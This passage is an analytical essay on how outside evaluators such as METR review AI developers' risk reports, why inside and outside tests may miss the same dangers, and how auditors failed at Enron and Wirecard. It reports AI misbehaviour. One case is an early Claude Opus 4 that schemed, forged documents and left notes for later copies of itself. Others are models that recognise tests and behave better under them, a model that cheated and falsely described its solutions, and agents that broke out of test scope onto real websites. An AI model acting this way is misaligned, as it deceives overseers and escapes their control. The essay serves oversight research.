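METR's best-documented disagreement with Anthropic is about the evidence for a conclusion that both accept. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. One fear is that a model able to do AI research could make AI advance faster than anyone can make it safe.

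Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show the limits of its abilities. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

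The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have ticked that box, so even 16 identical answers couldn't show that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged the five and later said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic wrote in its report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

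METR saw only summaries of these conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so if someone had misread the question and ticked the lowest box, nobody would have asked them about it.

The survey's wording may have affected the answers too. Employees were told that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the table with the key question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. This suggests that a survey is a poor way to measure the risk, but not that the real risk was higher than Anthropic said, since the same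 mistake would lead employees to overrate a model.

Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research. METR objected that a model could still speed up AI progress massively if it ran all the experiments and analyzed the results while humans chose the direction. This was METR's most important objection, and it would have applied even if the survey had been perfect.

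METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It relied instead on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model having been public for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's evidence.

Some of this reassurance didn't exist when Anthropic released the model. METR's review therefore supports the claim that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic had shown this beforehand. METR's March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 also took the weeks since release into account. Waiting to see what happens is a reasonable check if a model turns out to be harmless, but if it is dangerous, people may find out only after it has done harm.

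### Nine weeks and an unused veto

Anthropic gave METR the first non-public material for the review on March 6. METR sent a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. It sent two finished versions on April 27 and published both on May 8.

The original version of METR's review covers the report as Anthropic wrote it. The updated version assumes two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The report would say that one employee never directly answered the key question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's software. These changes removed one significant complaint and one minor one, but they didn't affect the survey's other faults or METR's verdict. METR recommended that readers use the original, which is sensible because someone who read only the updated version might not know what the public summary first said.

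Anthropic could have redacted METR's review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR says it wants later agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. An evaluator may soften its criticism when it knows the company can block publication, though METR's verdict was still critical in this case.

Nine weeks is a long time in this industry, and the review doesn't apply to the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had models of that class in February, so METR and Anthropic spent the whole review arguing about a model that was no longer the company's best.

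### Did the August report repeat the faults?

Anthropic's next risk report came out in mid-August, and METR reviewed two of its sections.

The first review, published on October 20, covers misalignment, the risk that models act on aims their developer didn't intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight because it used only the internal version of the report. As before, Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. In thezvi's summary, METR questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

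The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), returned to automated research, this time with extensive access to internal data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Some of February's problems had returned. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests were still too easy for its models, and that the company kept its rating of "low" with noticeably less conviction. But Anthropic had at least partly addressed METR's objection about full automation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a new threshold for automated AI research and now discusses how much AI is speeding up the company's work.

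Anthropic's public wording was again more reassuring than its evidence. Its published report described a considerable speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

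The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The difference matters because a rough doubling of the pace of AI progress can help trigger the outside review that Anthropic's policy requires. A company at 1.97 can truthfully say it is below two, but a reader would not guess how close it is.

METR and Anthropic could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the threshold, if one counted the whole acceleration in progress and the other counted only the part due to AI. In its companion assessment, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration. If AI caused two-thirds of it, AI alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast as before, which is further from a doubling.

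Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, was less cautious than METR's review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She was judging the company's position in the fall, so her view is compatible with METR's statement about July.

### Five reviews, one bottom line

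In each of its five published reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but has found Anthropic's arguments less convincing.

| Published | What Anthropic assessed | METR on the risk | METR on Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Low | Mostly adequate |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Several claims weak without more analysis |
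| May 8, 2026 | Automated research, February report | Very low | Evidence inadequate |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Low, by thezvi's summary | Methodology questioned, by thezvi's summary |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated research, August report | Low | Early warning threshold plausibly crossed already |

The simplest explanation for the agreement is that the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous, which METR gave as a reason in 2025. Another is that the two sides settle many disagreements before anyone else sees them. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published one listed 3 and 9, mainly because Anthropic had improved its report. Improving a report before publication is a good use of a reviewer, but it means the published list understates how many issues the reviewer found. Publishing two versions, as METR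 did in May, solves that problem with little extra work.

The reviews also contain little about whether the risk is acceptable. METR judges whether a risk is "low" or "very low", but not whether the company should go ahead at that level. A developer and an evaluator who agree that the risk of catastrophe is "low" could still have quite different views on what the developer may do at that level of risk.

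### Advice the developer can decline

OpenAI and the outsiders it asked to review its tests of gpt-oss disagreed over whether it had looked hard enough for danger. According to OpenAI's August 2025 model card, the reviewers, who included METR, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as most urgent by the reviewers. For example, it added training data on fixing failed laboratory procedures and replaced an outdated virology test.

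OpenAI declined an urgent recommendation to let the model make many attempts and keep the best in all the relevant tests. It had tried this in some of its tests of AI research ability and expected little gain from doing more. OpenAI may have been right, but the reviewers couldn't retrain the model to find out. METR published its account of its recommendations and OpenAI's response on October 23, about eleven weeks after the model became available for anyone to download.

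In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it inside or outside the company, because it schemed so often when deception would help it reach a goal. Anthropic described the results in the model's system card that May. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading programs, forge legal documents, or leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts probably wouldn't have worked in practice.

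Anthropic replied that it had already seen similar problems in that version and had substantially reduced them in later ones. It then released a later version, so it didn't exactly overrule Apollo's advice, which was about an earlier version that customers never received.

Apollo's advice was about acceptable risk, but Anthropic's reply shifted the dispute to whether the finished model still schemed. Apollo could have helped answer that by repeating its tests, but the system card does not describe any repeat tests. The public had to rely on Anthropic's own testing of the finished model. An evaluator that advises against a release should get to test the repaired model, because otherwise the developer can answer any warning by saying it has fixed the problem.

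### Who decides

In all these cases, the developer made the decision. The thresholds in the policies it uses to judge itself can also change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that the central principle of Anthropic's policy is trust, because the company can change the policy at any time.

There are good reasons not to simply hand the decision to evaluators, who can be wrong in either direction and don't bear the consequences of a needless delay. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also says its view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. If it had published after the first batch, its report would have included a view it later dropped.

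The alternatives below give the evaluator increasing influence, and its mistakes become more expensive as they do.

#### A published dissent

The evaluator can publish its disagreement and leave the decision with the developer. This is roughly what METR did in May. Customers, journalists and lawmakers can then ask the company why it went ahead.

If the evaluator is wrong, the developer can say so publicly without delaying the release. The error mostly damages reputations, including the evaluator's own. But this works only if other people can see enough to judge who is right. METR's assessment of October's pace leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, so an outside expert can't catch mistakes by either METR or Anthropic. In a public reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish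 acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup could help others go faster.

#### A graded opinion

Financial auditors choose from four standard opinions. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the accounts are fair in all important respects. A qualified opinion means they are fair except for a stated problem. An adverse opinion means they are misleading as a whole, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion.

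METR's May verdict doesn't fit any of these well, because METR found the conclusion right but the evidence for it inadequate. But auditors of large US companies also give a separate opinion on the company's controls over its financial reporting. An auditor can find that this year's accounts are right but that the process behind them is too weak to rely on next year. An AI evaluator could likewise give one grade for the level of risk and another for the developer's ability to assess it. In May, Anthropic would have passed on the risk and failed on the assessment. Readers would understand those two grades faster than METR's table of claims.

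A wrong grade is harder to correct than a wrong paragraph in a report, because people repeat the grade and forget the reasons. A developer that gets an unfair "adverse" may lose customers before anyone reads its reply. An undeserved clean grade could do more harm, since nobody would have a reason to look again. Grades also encourage developers to shop for a lenient evaluator. When a US listed company changes its auditor, it must publicly disclose the change and any recent serious disagreements with the old one. The old auditor then writes a letter saying whether the company's account is accurate. AI developers could adopt the same rule now.

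#### A second evaluator

A second evaluator is most useful in disputes over facts. Another team could rerun the 40 conversations against the current classifier in a few days, which would expose the mistake if the first team had attacked an old version. In disputes over what the evidence means, a second opinion is still worth having, though it may leave the board with two experts who disagree. A second evaluator can't settle disputes over how much risk is acceptable.

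A second evaluator will not catch the first one's mistake if it uses the same methods or sees the first report before forming its own view. If the developer picks the second evaluator only after getting a bad result, it will be tempted to pick a friendly one and publish only that report. The developer and the first evaluator should therefore name the second evaluator in their original contract, give it the same access as the first, and publish both opinions.

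In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released both an internal review and METR's review. Anthropic's August 2026 report includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment, though a review by the model being assessed is not independent. Evaluators can't always share findings freely. In 2025, for example, METR needed permission to talk to Apollo about what it had seen in the early version of Opus 4.

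#### A written reply from the board

The developer's board could be required to answer a serious dissent in writing before a release, saying whether it accepts the finding and, if not, why not. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes, works somewhat like this. It can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

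Having the directors reply in writing to an evaluator's warning is the least burdensome way to handle a mistaken evaluator, since the directors can explain the mistake and go ahead. If the evaluator turns out to have been right, the reply is a record of what the directors knew and how they reasoned. However, managers may write the reply and the directors may only sign it. Overcautious directors might also delay a safe model because rejecting a warning in writing feels dangerous.

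McCandlish replied to METR on the day it published, but he did so as an executive rather than for the board. He agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the redactions. He left the question of how well Anthropic was following its own policy to a company report he promised for the following weeks.

#### A regulator that can stop the release

The last option is to let a public authority decide. The European Commission already has some power to keep models off the EU market, and Amodei says he argued in June that the US government should be able to block releases. Of the five options, only this one takes the decision away from the developer. It makes the most sense for disputes over acceptable risk, where the people who might be harmed have no say in the company's choice.

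The effect of a disagreement would depend on whether the developer has to prove that a model is safe or the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous. If developers had to prove safety, as drug companies must before selling a medicine, METR's finding that the evidence was inadequate would have been a reason to hold back Opus 4.6. If the regulator had to prove danger, the same finding would have changed nothing. Requiring proof of safety would have delayed a model that, as far as METR can tell, posed very little risk, but such a delay might be worth it for a more capable model.

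A mistaken warning does the most harm when it reaches a regulator, because the regulator may block a harmless model for everyone. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 kept it offline for almost three weeks over an attack that Anthropic considered minor. A regulator can limit the damage by checking the evidence itself, hearing the developer first when there is time, and letting an emergency order expire unless it finds grounds to renew it. Developers would also need a fast appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. US national banks, for example, can take a disputed finding to an ombudsman who is independent of the examiners.

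An evaluator can also mislead a regulator by missing a danger. If officials approve a model based on a weak test, they may be slow to admit the mistake when someone else finds the danger. The law should let them reopen an approval on new evidence, and should not treat the approval as proof that the developer was careful.

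## Do inside and outside tests miss the same dangers?

In all five of its published reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk. That agreement is more reassuring if METR could have noticed a danger that Anthropic missed, because two checks that fail for the same reasons can agree even when a model is unsafe.

### How often two checks both miss

Suppose a company's tests miss a danger with probability p₁ and an outsider's tests miss it with probability p₂. The chance that both miss it is

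p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0, knowing that the company missed a danger gives no clue about whether the outsider will miss it too. If r is 1, the outsider misses exactly what the company misses. When each misses 10% of dangers, the formula gives these results:

| r | Both miss | Share of the company's misses that the outsider catches |
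|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A less skilled outsider can therefore be the better choice. If an outsider misses 30% of dangers but its misses are independent of the company's, both miss only 3%. With an outsider as good as the company and an r of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. The weaker outsider is better as long as its own r stays below about 0.18.

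Two teams can have a high r even if they have never met, because some dangers are hard for everyone to find. Suppose 90% of dangers are easy to find, and each team misses 2% of those. The other 10% are hard, and each team misses 82% of them. Each team still misses 10% overall, but almost 7% of all dangers are missed by both teams, and r is 0.64. To bring r down, the outsider has to be good at finding the dangers that the company finds hard.

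### The same model and the same briefing

If a developer retrains a model after its own staff and an outside evaluator have tested it, both will miss any danger that the retraining introduced, however good their tests were. Both can also miss a danger because they rely on the same wrong information. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic missed that its classifiers against biological weapons weren't running on contractors' platforms, and an outsider who relied on the report would have repeated the mistake. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a safeguard's documentation describes its intended design, which may differ from how it runs in practice. Outside evaluators can partly protect against these problems by testing the public product after release and choosing for themselves which logs to read.

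Developers and evaluators may also use the same benchmarks. If both ask a model the same questions about pathogens, they may both measure general knowledge of microbiology and miss that the model is unusually good at rescuing a failed experiment. Lists of threats have similar gaps. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company often creates a fixed test after it has identified a way a model fails. An outsider who borrows those tests will mainly look for failures OpenAI already knows about. There is little direct evidence of how much this overlap raises r, though it's hard to see how it wouldn't.

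### AI graders that make the same mistakes

Developers and evaluators often have AI models grade test results because there are too many for people to read. The Hugging Face investigators did the same with transcripts. If the developers' graders overlook the same things as the evaluators' graders, both groups will miss them.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the more accurate models shared many errors even across companies.

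Shared mistakes affect grading, because a model tends to accept an answer it would have given itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Both comparisons measured similarity on multiple-choice questions, and the first can't show that similarity caused the higher marks.

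The published figures closest to r come from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was wrong about 8% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Given those numbers, the formula predicts that two of these judges will both be wrong in 4.8% of cases, about seven times the rate for independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors were actually 7.7 times as frequent as they would be for independent judges. On 300 safety-related pairs, the three judges were right only 71% of the time and the correlation was 0.60.

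An evaluator can't solve this just by using a rival company's model as its grader. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small, freely downloadable ones was only 0.07. Although the small models were wrong about a third of the time, by the formula a leading model and a small one would both be wrong in 3.6% of cases, less often than two leading models. But they would disagree in about 35% of cases, compared with 6% for two leading models, and a person would have to settle each disagreement.

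Adding more AI graders helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge the relationship between paired sentences and found that together they provided about as much information as two independent judges. The comparable figures for human annotators were between four and six. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. It would therefore be a mistake in a safety test to discard a lone warning just because the other graders voted against it.

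### Models that notice the test

A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could get past any number of evaluators. Suppose 5% of its dangerous behaviors never appear in tests for this reason, and two teams each independently miss 5% of the rest. Each team then misses just under 10% overall, and both miss about 5.2%, so the correlation between their misses, r, is about 0.49. Adding a third and fourth team could bring the share that every team misses close to 5%, but not below it.

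Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell tests from real use in 746 transcripts. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three leading developers scored higher than its predecessors. Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026). But *EvalDetectBench* asked the models directly, so its scores probably overstate how often models notice a test unprompted. The scores also don't show whether a model behaves differently once it has noticed.

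Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reports that a model acted covertly more often when its written thoughts about being tested were removed, and less often when such thoughts were added. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then fell from 34% of attempts to 7%, while cheating by the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

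peralice also nearly dismissed some of the cheating that the automated graders had caught. Fable 5.2 described its solutions so plausibly that the graders seemed to be wrong, until a closer look at the code showed that the descriptions were false. A company reviewer in a hurry could easily make the same mistake.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' behavior changed little when the models said they were being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research also told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks to serve long-term goals. If he is right, models are less likely to be hiding the same dangers from both inside and outside testers.

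OpenAI found that tests can also make a model look worse than it is. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in roughly similar real programming work. Depending on the model, they wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Yet they respected the warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test.

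This may be because many models misjudged the purpose of the test. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they heeded them 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they heeded them 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. This error produces false alarms rather than missed dangers, but it would mislead inside and outside testers in the same way.

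Records of real use partly help, because the model has less reason to suspect a test. Developers have better access to these records. METR's agreement with Anthropic, for example, excludes customer data, so an outside evaluator may have to rely on artificial tests while the company can observe its models in real use. An evaluator can also decline to give an opinion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions one that refused to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. The refusal was probably more useful to readers than a good result that nobody could interpret.

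But evaluators can't be sure when to do this. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari writes that Anthropic's 2026 risk report says models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### People who learned the job together

Inside and outside testers often come from the same small community. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the fall, had earlier worked with Hobbhahn and with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research on a paper about scheming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) is a more recent collaboration between a researcher who worked at Apollo and one who worked at OpenAI.

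Such collaboration probably makes both sides better at testing, but it may also give them the same idea of what a scheming model would do. Suppose it reduces each side's misses from 10% to 7% but raises the correlation between their misses, r, from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of dangers that both miss then rises from 3.7% to 4.4%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either effect, but in principle two teams can both improve and still protect the public less well together.

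### One faulty test environment, several developers

In the summer of 2026, several AI models went beyond the limits outside testers had set. OpenAI (2026) described two such cases on August 4, both in tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards.

In one case, the testing firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

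Irregular told OpenAI that other labs' models had been involved in related incidents in the same environment. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real companies during evaluations in 2026, and accounts of Meta's and Google's cases named Irregular. OpenAI's statement doesn't say which other labs were affected, so it doesn't establish that all these cases had the same cause. It does show that one firm's environment caused problems for more than one developer, so a developer that thought its outside check was separate shared a weakness with its rivals.

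In the other case, UK AISI began a test on July 25 and deliberately gave the agents live internet access, so that they would work under conditions closer to those of a real attacker. It told them which simulated networks they could attack, but not what they could do on the open internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of these, and another lab's models for the rest. UK AISI discovered the problem on July 28, when its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour.

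Irregular connected its environment by mistake and UK AISI did so on purpose, but in both cases the testers relied on boundaries that the environment didn't enforce. One of the events at UK AISI also depended on an earlier one, because GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left exposed.

These were failures to contain a model, not dangers that a test overlooked, so they can't be used to estimate r. They are still a warning about relying on a few testing firms. OpenAI wants the industry to strengthen its shared practices for risky tests, and Irregular is writing a paper on how to run them securely. Better practices should make accidents rarer at each firm, but if every firm copies the same design, a flaw in it will affect all of them.

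### What outsiders find anyway

Outsiders find dangers that insiders have missed, so r must be below 1. CAISI and UK AISI both found flaws in OpenAI's products, and METR's staff found new weaknesses in the monitoring systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is harder to tell how far below 1 r is, because nobody can count the dangers that both sides missed.

The overlap between inside and outside findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals they haven't caught. Suppose a developer finds 40 flaws, an evaluator finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. If the two searches were independent, the total number of flaws would be about 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain. If the teams tend to miss the same flaws, the true number is higher, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum. Evaluators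 could make this calculation possible by publishing how many of their findings the developer already knew about.

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes repeating a developer's test from using an independent method, and each leaves different errors undetected. Repeating a test that has the wrong questions reproduces the flaw, while an evaluator with its own method may not notice that the developer added up its scores wrongly. It's worth doing both when the model is close to a dangerous threshold.

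The forum also suggests giving outside attackers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time rediscovering them. This could even make r slightly negative, because the outsiders would concentrate on places where the company hadn't found anything. But the list might limit their attention to the company's idea of the problem. They could work without the list for the first few days and then use it to decide where to look next.

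### Which differences help most?

No published study seems to have measured the correlation (r) between a developer's safety tests and an outsider's, so any ranking of these differences is partly guesswork.

Using a different method probably lowers r the most, because it changes which dangers are hard to find. A team that examines a model's internal calculations may catch a deception that questioning would never reveal. Using different data probably has the next largest effect, and it may become more important than method as models get better at recognizing tests, since a clever new test is of little use if the model can tell it is being tested.

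Different incentives matter mainly after someone has seen a danger. They made the Gujarat auditors report more truthfully on pollution they could already measure, but they can't help an evaluator find a danger that its method misses.

Bringing in different people probably helps least when they use the same methods and data. Evidence from AI graders suggests this, since switching to another company's model made almost no difference. But people may differ from each other more than models do. Kohli's human annotators were more independent of each other than the AI judges were, so an evaluator that has already used one AI grader would probably gain more from adding a human reader than a second AI grader.

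Researchers could measure r by planting 200 known flaws in a test model and having a company team and an outside team search for them separately. If each team missed 20, they would share about two misses if their misses were independent, and about 11 if r were 0.5. A difference that large would be hard to explain by chance. The result would apply only to the kinds of flaws the researchers planted, and r could be higher for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

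## How did auditors and supervisors fail together at Enron and Wirecard?

Investigators have reconstructed what the outside overseers of Enron and Wirecard knew before each company collapsed. Enron, a US energy trader, went bankrupt in December 2001, and Wirecard, a German payments company, filed for insolvency in June 2020. Both had published false accounts for years, although each had a board, a leading audit firm and a state supervisor.

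### Enron's partnerships

Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran partnerships that did business with Enron, and one of his subordinates ran another. Accounting rules let Enron keep such a partnership's debts off its balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the partnership and had invested an amount equal to at least 3% of the partnership's assets. Some of the partnerships failed this test, but Enron left their debts out anyway.

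Other deals hid losses. Suppose Enron held shares worth $100 million, and a partnership promised to cover any fall in their price. If the shares fell to $40 million, Enron could report no loss, because the partnership owed it $60 million. But Enron had funded the partnership with its own stock, so it was insuring itself. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) concluded in their *Report of Investigation* for Enron's board that such deals had inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

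Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was in the best position to object. In 2000, Enron paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002). Andersen also charged $5.7 million for advice on the partnership deals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) adds that Andersen did internal audit work, which belongs to the third line of defense. The same firm therefore helped design the deals, worked on internal audit and gave the outside opinion on the accounts.

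Andersen saw much of what was wrong. Its staff privately described some of Enron's business as "form over substance transactions", and it warned the directors about high-risk accounting. In February 2001, an internal e-mail suggested that Andersen was worried about how Enron disclosed the partnerships. But a week later, an Andersen partner told the board's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure and would approve it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

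The Senate staff thought the consulting fees must have created a serious conflict of interest. They probably did, but even without consulting work, an auditor that resigned over the accounts would have lost $25 million a year in audit fees.

Andersen (2002) dismissed the directors' report as "nothing more than a self-review" that shifted the blame. The criticism had some merit, because one of the three directors who wrote the report had chaired the board's finance committee. But the Senate investigators, who had subpoena powers and criticized the directors just as harshly, also faulted Andersen.

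Enron's board approved Fastow's plan to run funds that traded with the company. The directors later said that management had hidden key facts from them, and Fastow did make far more money than he had led them to believe. But they had plenty of information about the risky accounting. They relied on management, which told them that Andersen had helped work out the accounting. They met about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated deals.

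The credit rating agencies Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch rated Enron a safe investment until four days before it went bankrupt. They could ask for information that investors never saw, and could threaten to withdraw a rating if they didn't get it. But when Enron claimed not to know how much its trading business earned, they accepted the answer.

Analysts at Moody's and Fitch admitted they hadn't fully understood the note in Enron's accounts about the partnership deals. S&P's analysts assumed the note described deals they already knew about, and didn't read a second filing that named Fastow. An S&P manager told senators that the agency relied on the audited accounts, and said, "We are not forensic accountants."

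The SEC relies on private auditors to check companies' figures, and it reads only some of the reports that companies file. It aimed to review each company every three years. It finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so the next review wasn't due until 2002. Its reviewers skipped the reports for 1998, 1999 and 2000, although the 2000 report contained the note about the partnerships and a list of affiliated companies more than 50 pages long.

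The Senate staff conceded that a review of Enron's 2000 report would probably have come too late to do more than hasten the collapse. They also said that much of the fraud could not be seen in the filings. A more diligent SEC might therefore have asked useful questions, but it would still have needed someone to verify the answers.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard processed card payments. It said that in countries where it had no licence, it worked through partner companies, and that trustees held some of the resulting money in escrow accounts. The Financial Times reported that three of these partners had supplied 95% of Wirecard's operating profit in 2016. By 2020, the escrow accounts supposedly held €1.9 billion, but the money did not exist.

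The audit firm EY gave Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for years, including in April 2019. According to the Financial Times, for three years EY didn't ask the Singapore bank that supposedly held Wirecard's money to confirm the balances, and instead relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard. EY blamed an elaborate fraud designed to deceive it. An accountant who examined EY's files for the German parliament's committee of inquiry concluded in 2021 that the firm had missed signs of fraud and relied too much on what Wirecard's executives told it.

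Two bodies checked listed companies' accounts on the state's behalf. A private association, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), examined them first. The state supervisor, BaFin, could step in if the company refused to cooperate or rejected the findings, or if BaFin had substantial doubts about the examination.

The table lists the main warnings and what followed, based on the *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) by ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority.

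| Date | Warning | What the German bodies or EY did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | The Financial Times begins a series questioning Wirecard's accounts | FREP had already chosen the 2014 accounts for a routine examination |
| February 2016 | A research firm, Zatarra, alleges fraud and money laundering | BaFin investigates people suspected of manipulating the share price |
| September 2016 | A whistle-blower writes to FREP about the accounts | Three months later, FREP finds no sign of errors in the 2014 accounts |
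| February 2017 | *Manager Magazin* alleges doubtful accounting | BaFin asks FREP whether this changes its view, and FREP says no |
| January–February 2019 | The Financial Times reports forged contracts in Singapore | BaFin asks FREP for a new examination, investigates suspected market manipulation and bans short selling of Wirecard shares for two months |
| March–April 2019 | The Financial Times questions whether the partners' revenue exists | BaFin files a criminal complaint against traders and two journalists; EY gives a clean opinion |
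| October 2019 | The Financial Times reports inflated sales in Dubai and Ireland | FREP widens its examination but decides to wait for an investigation by KPMG |

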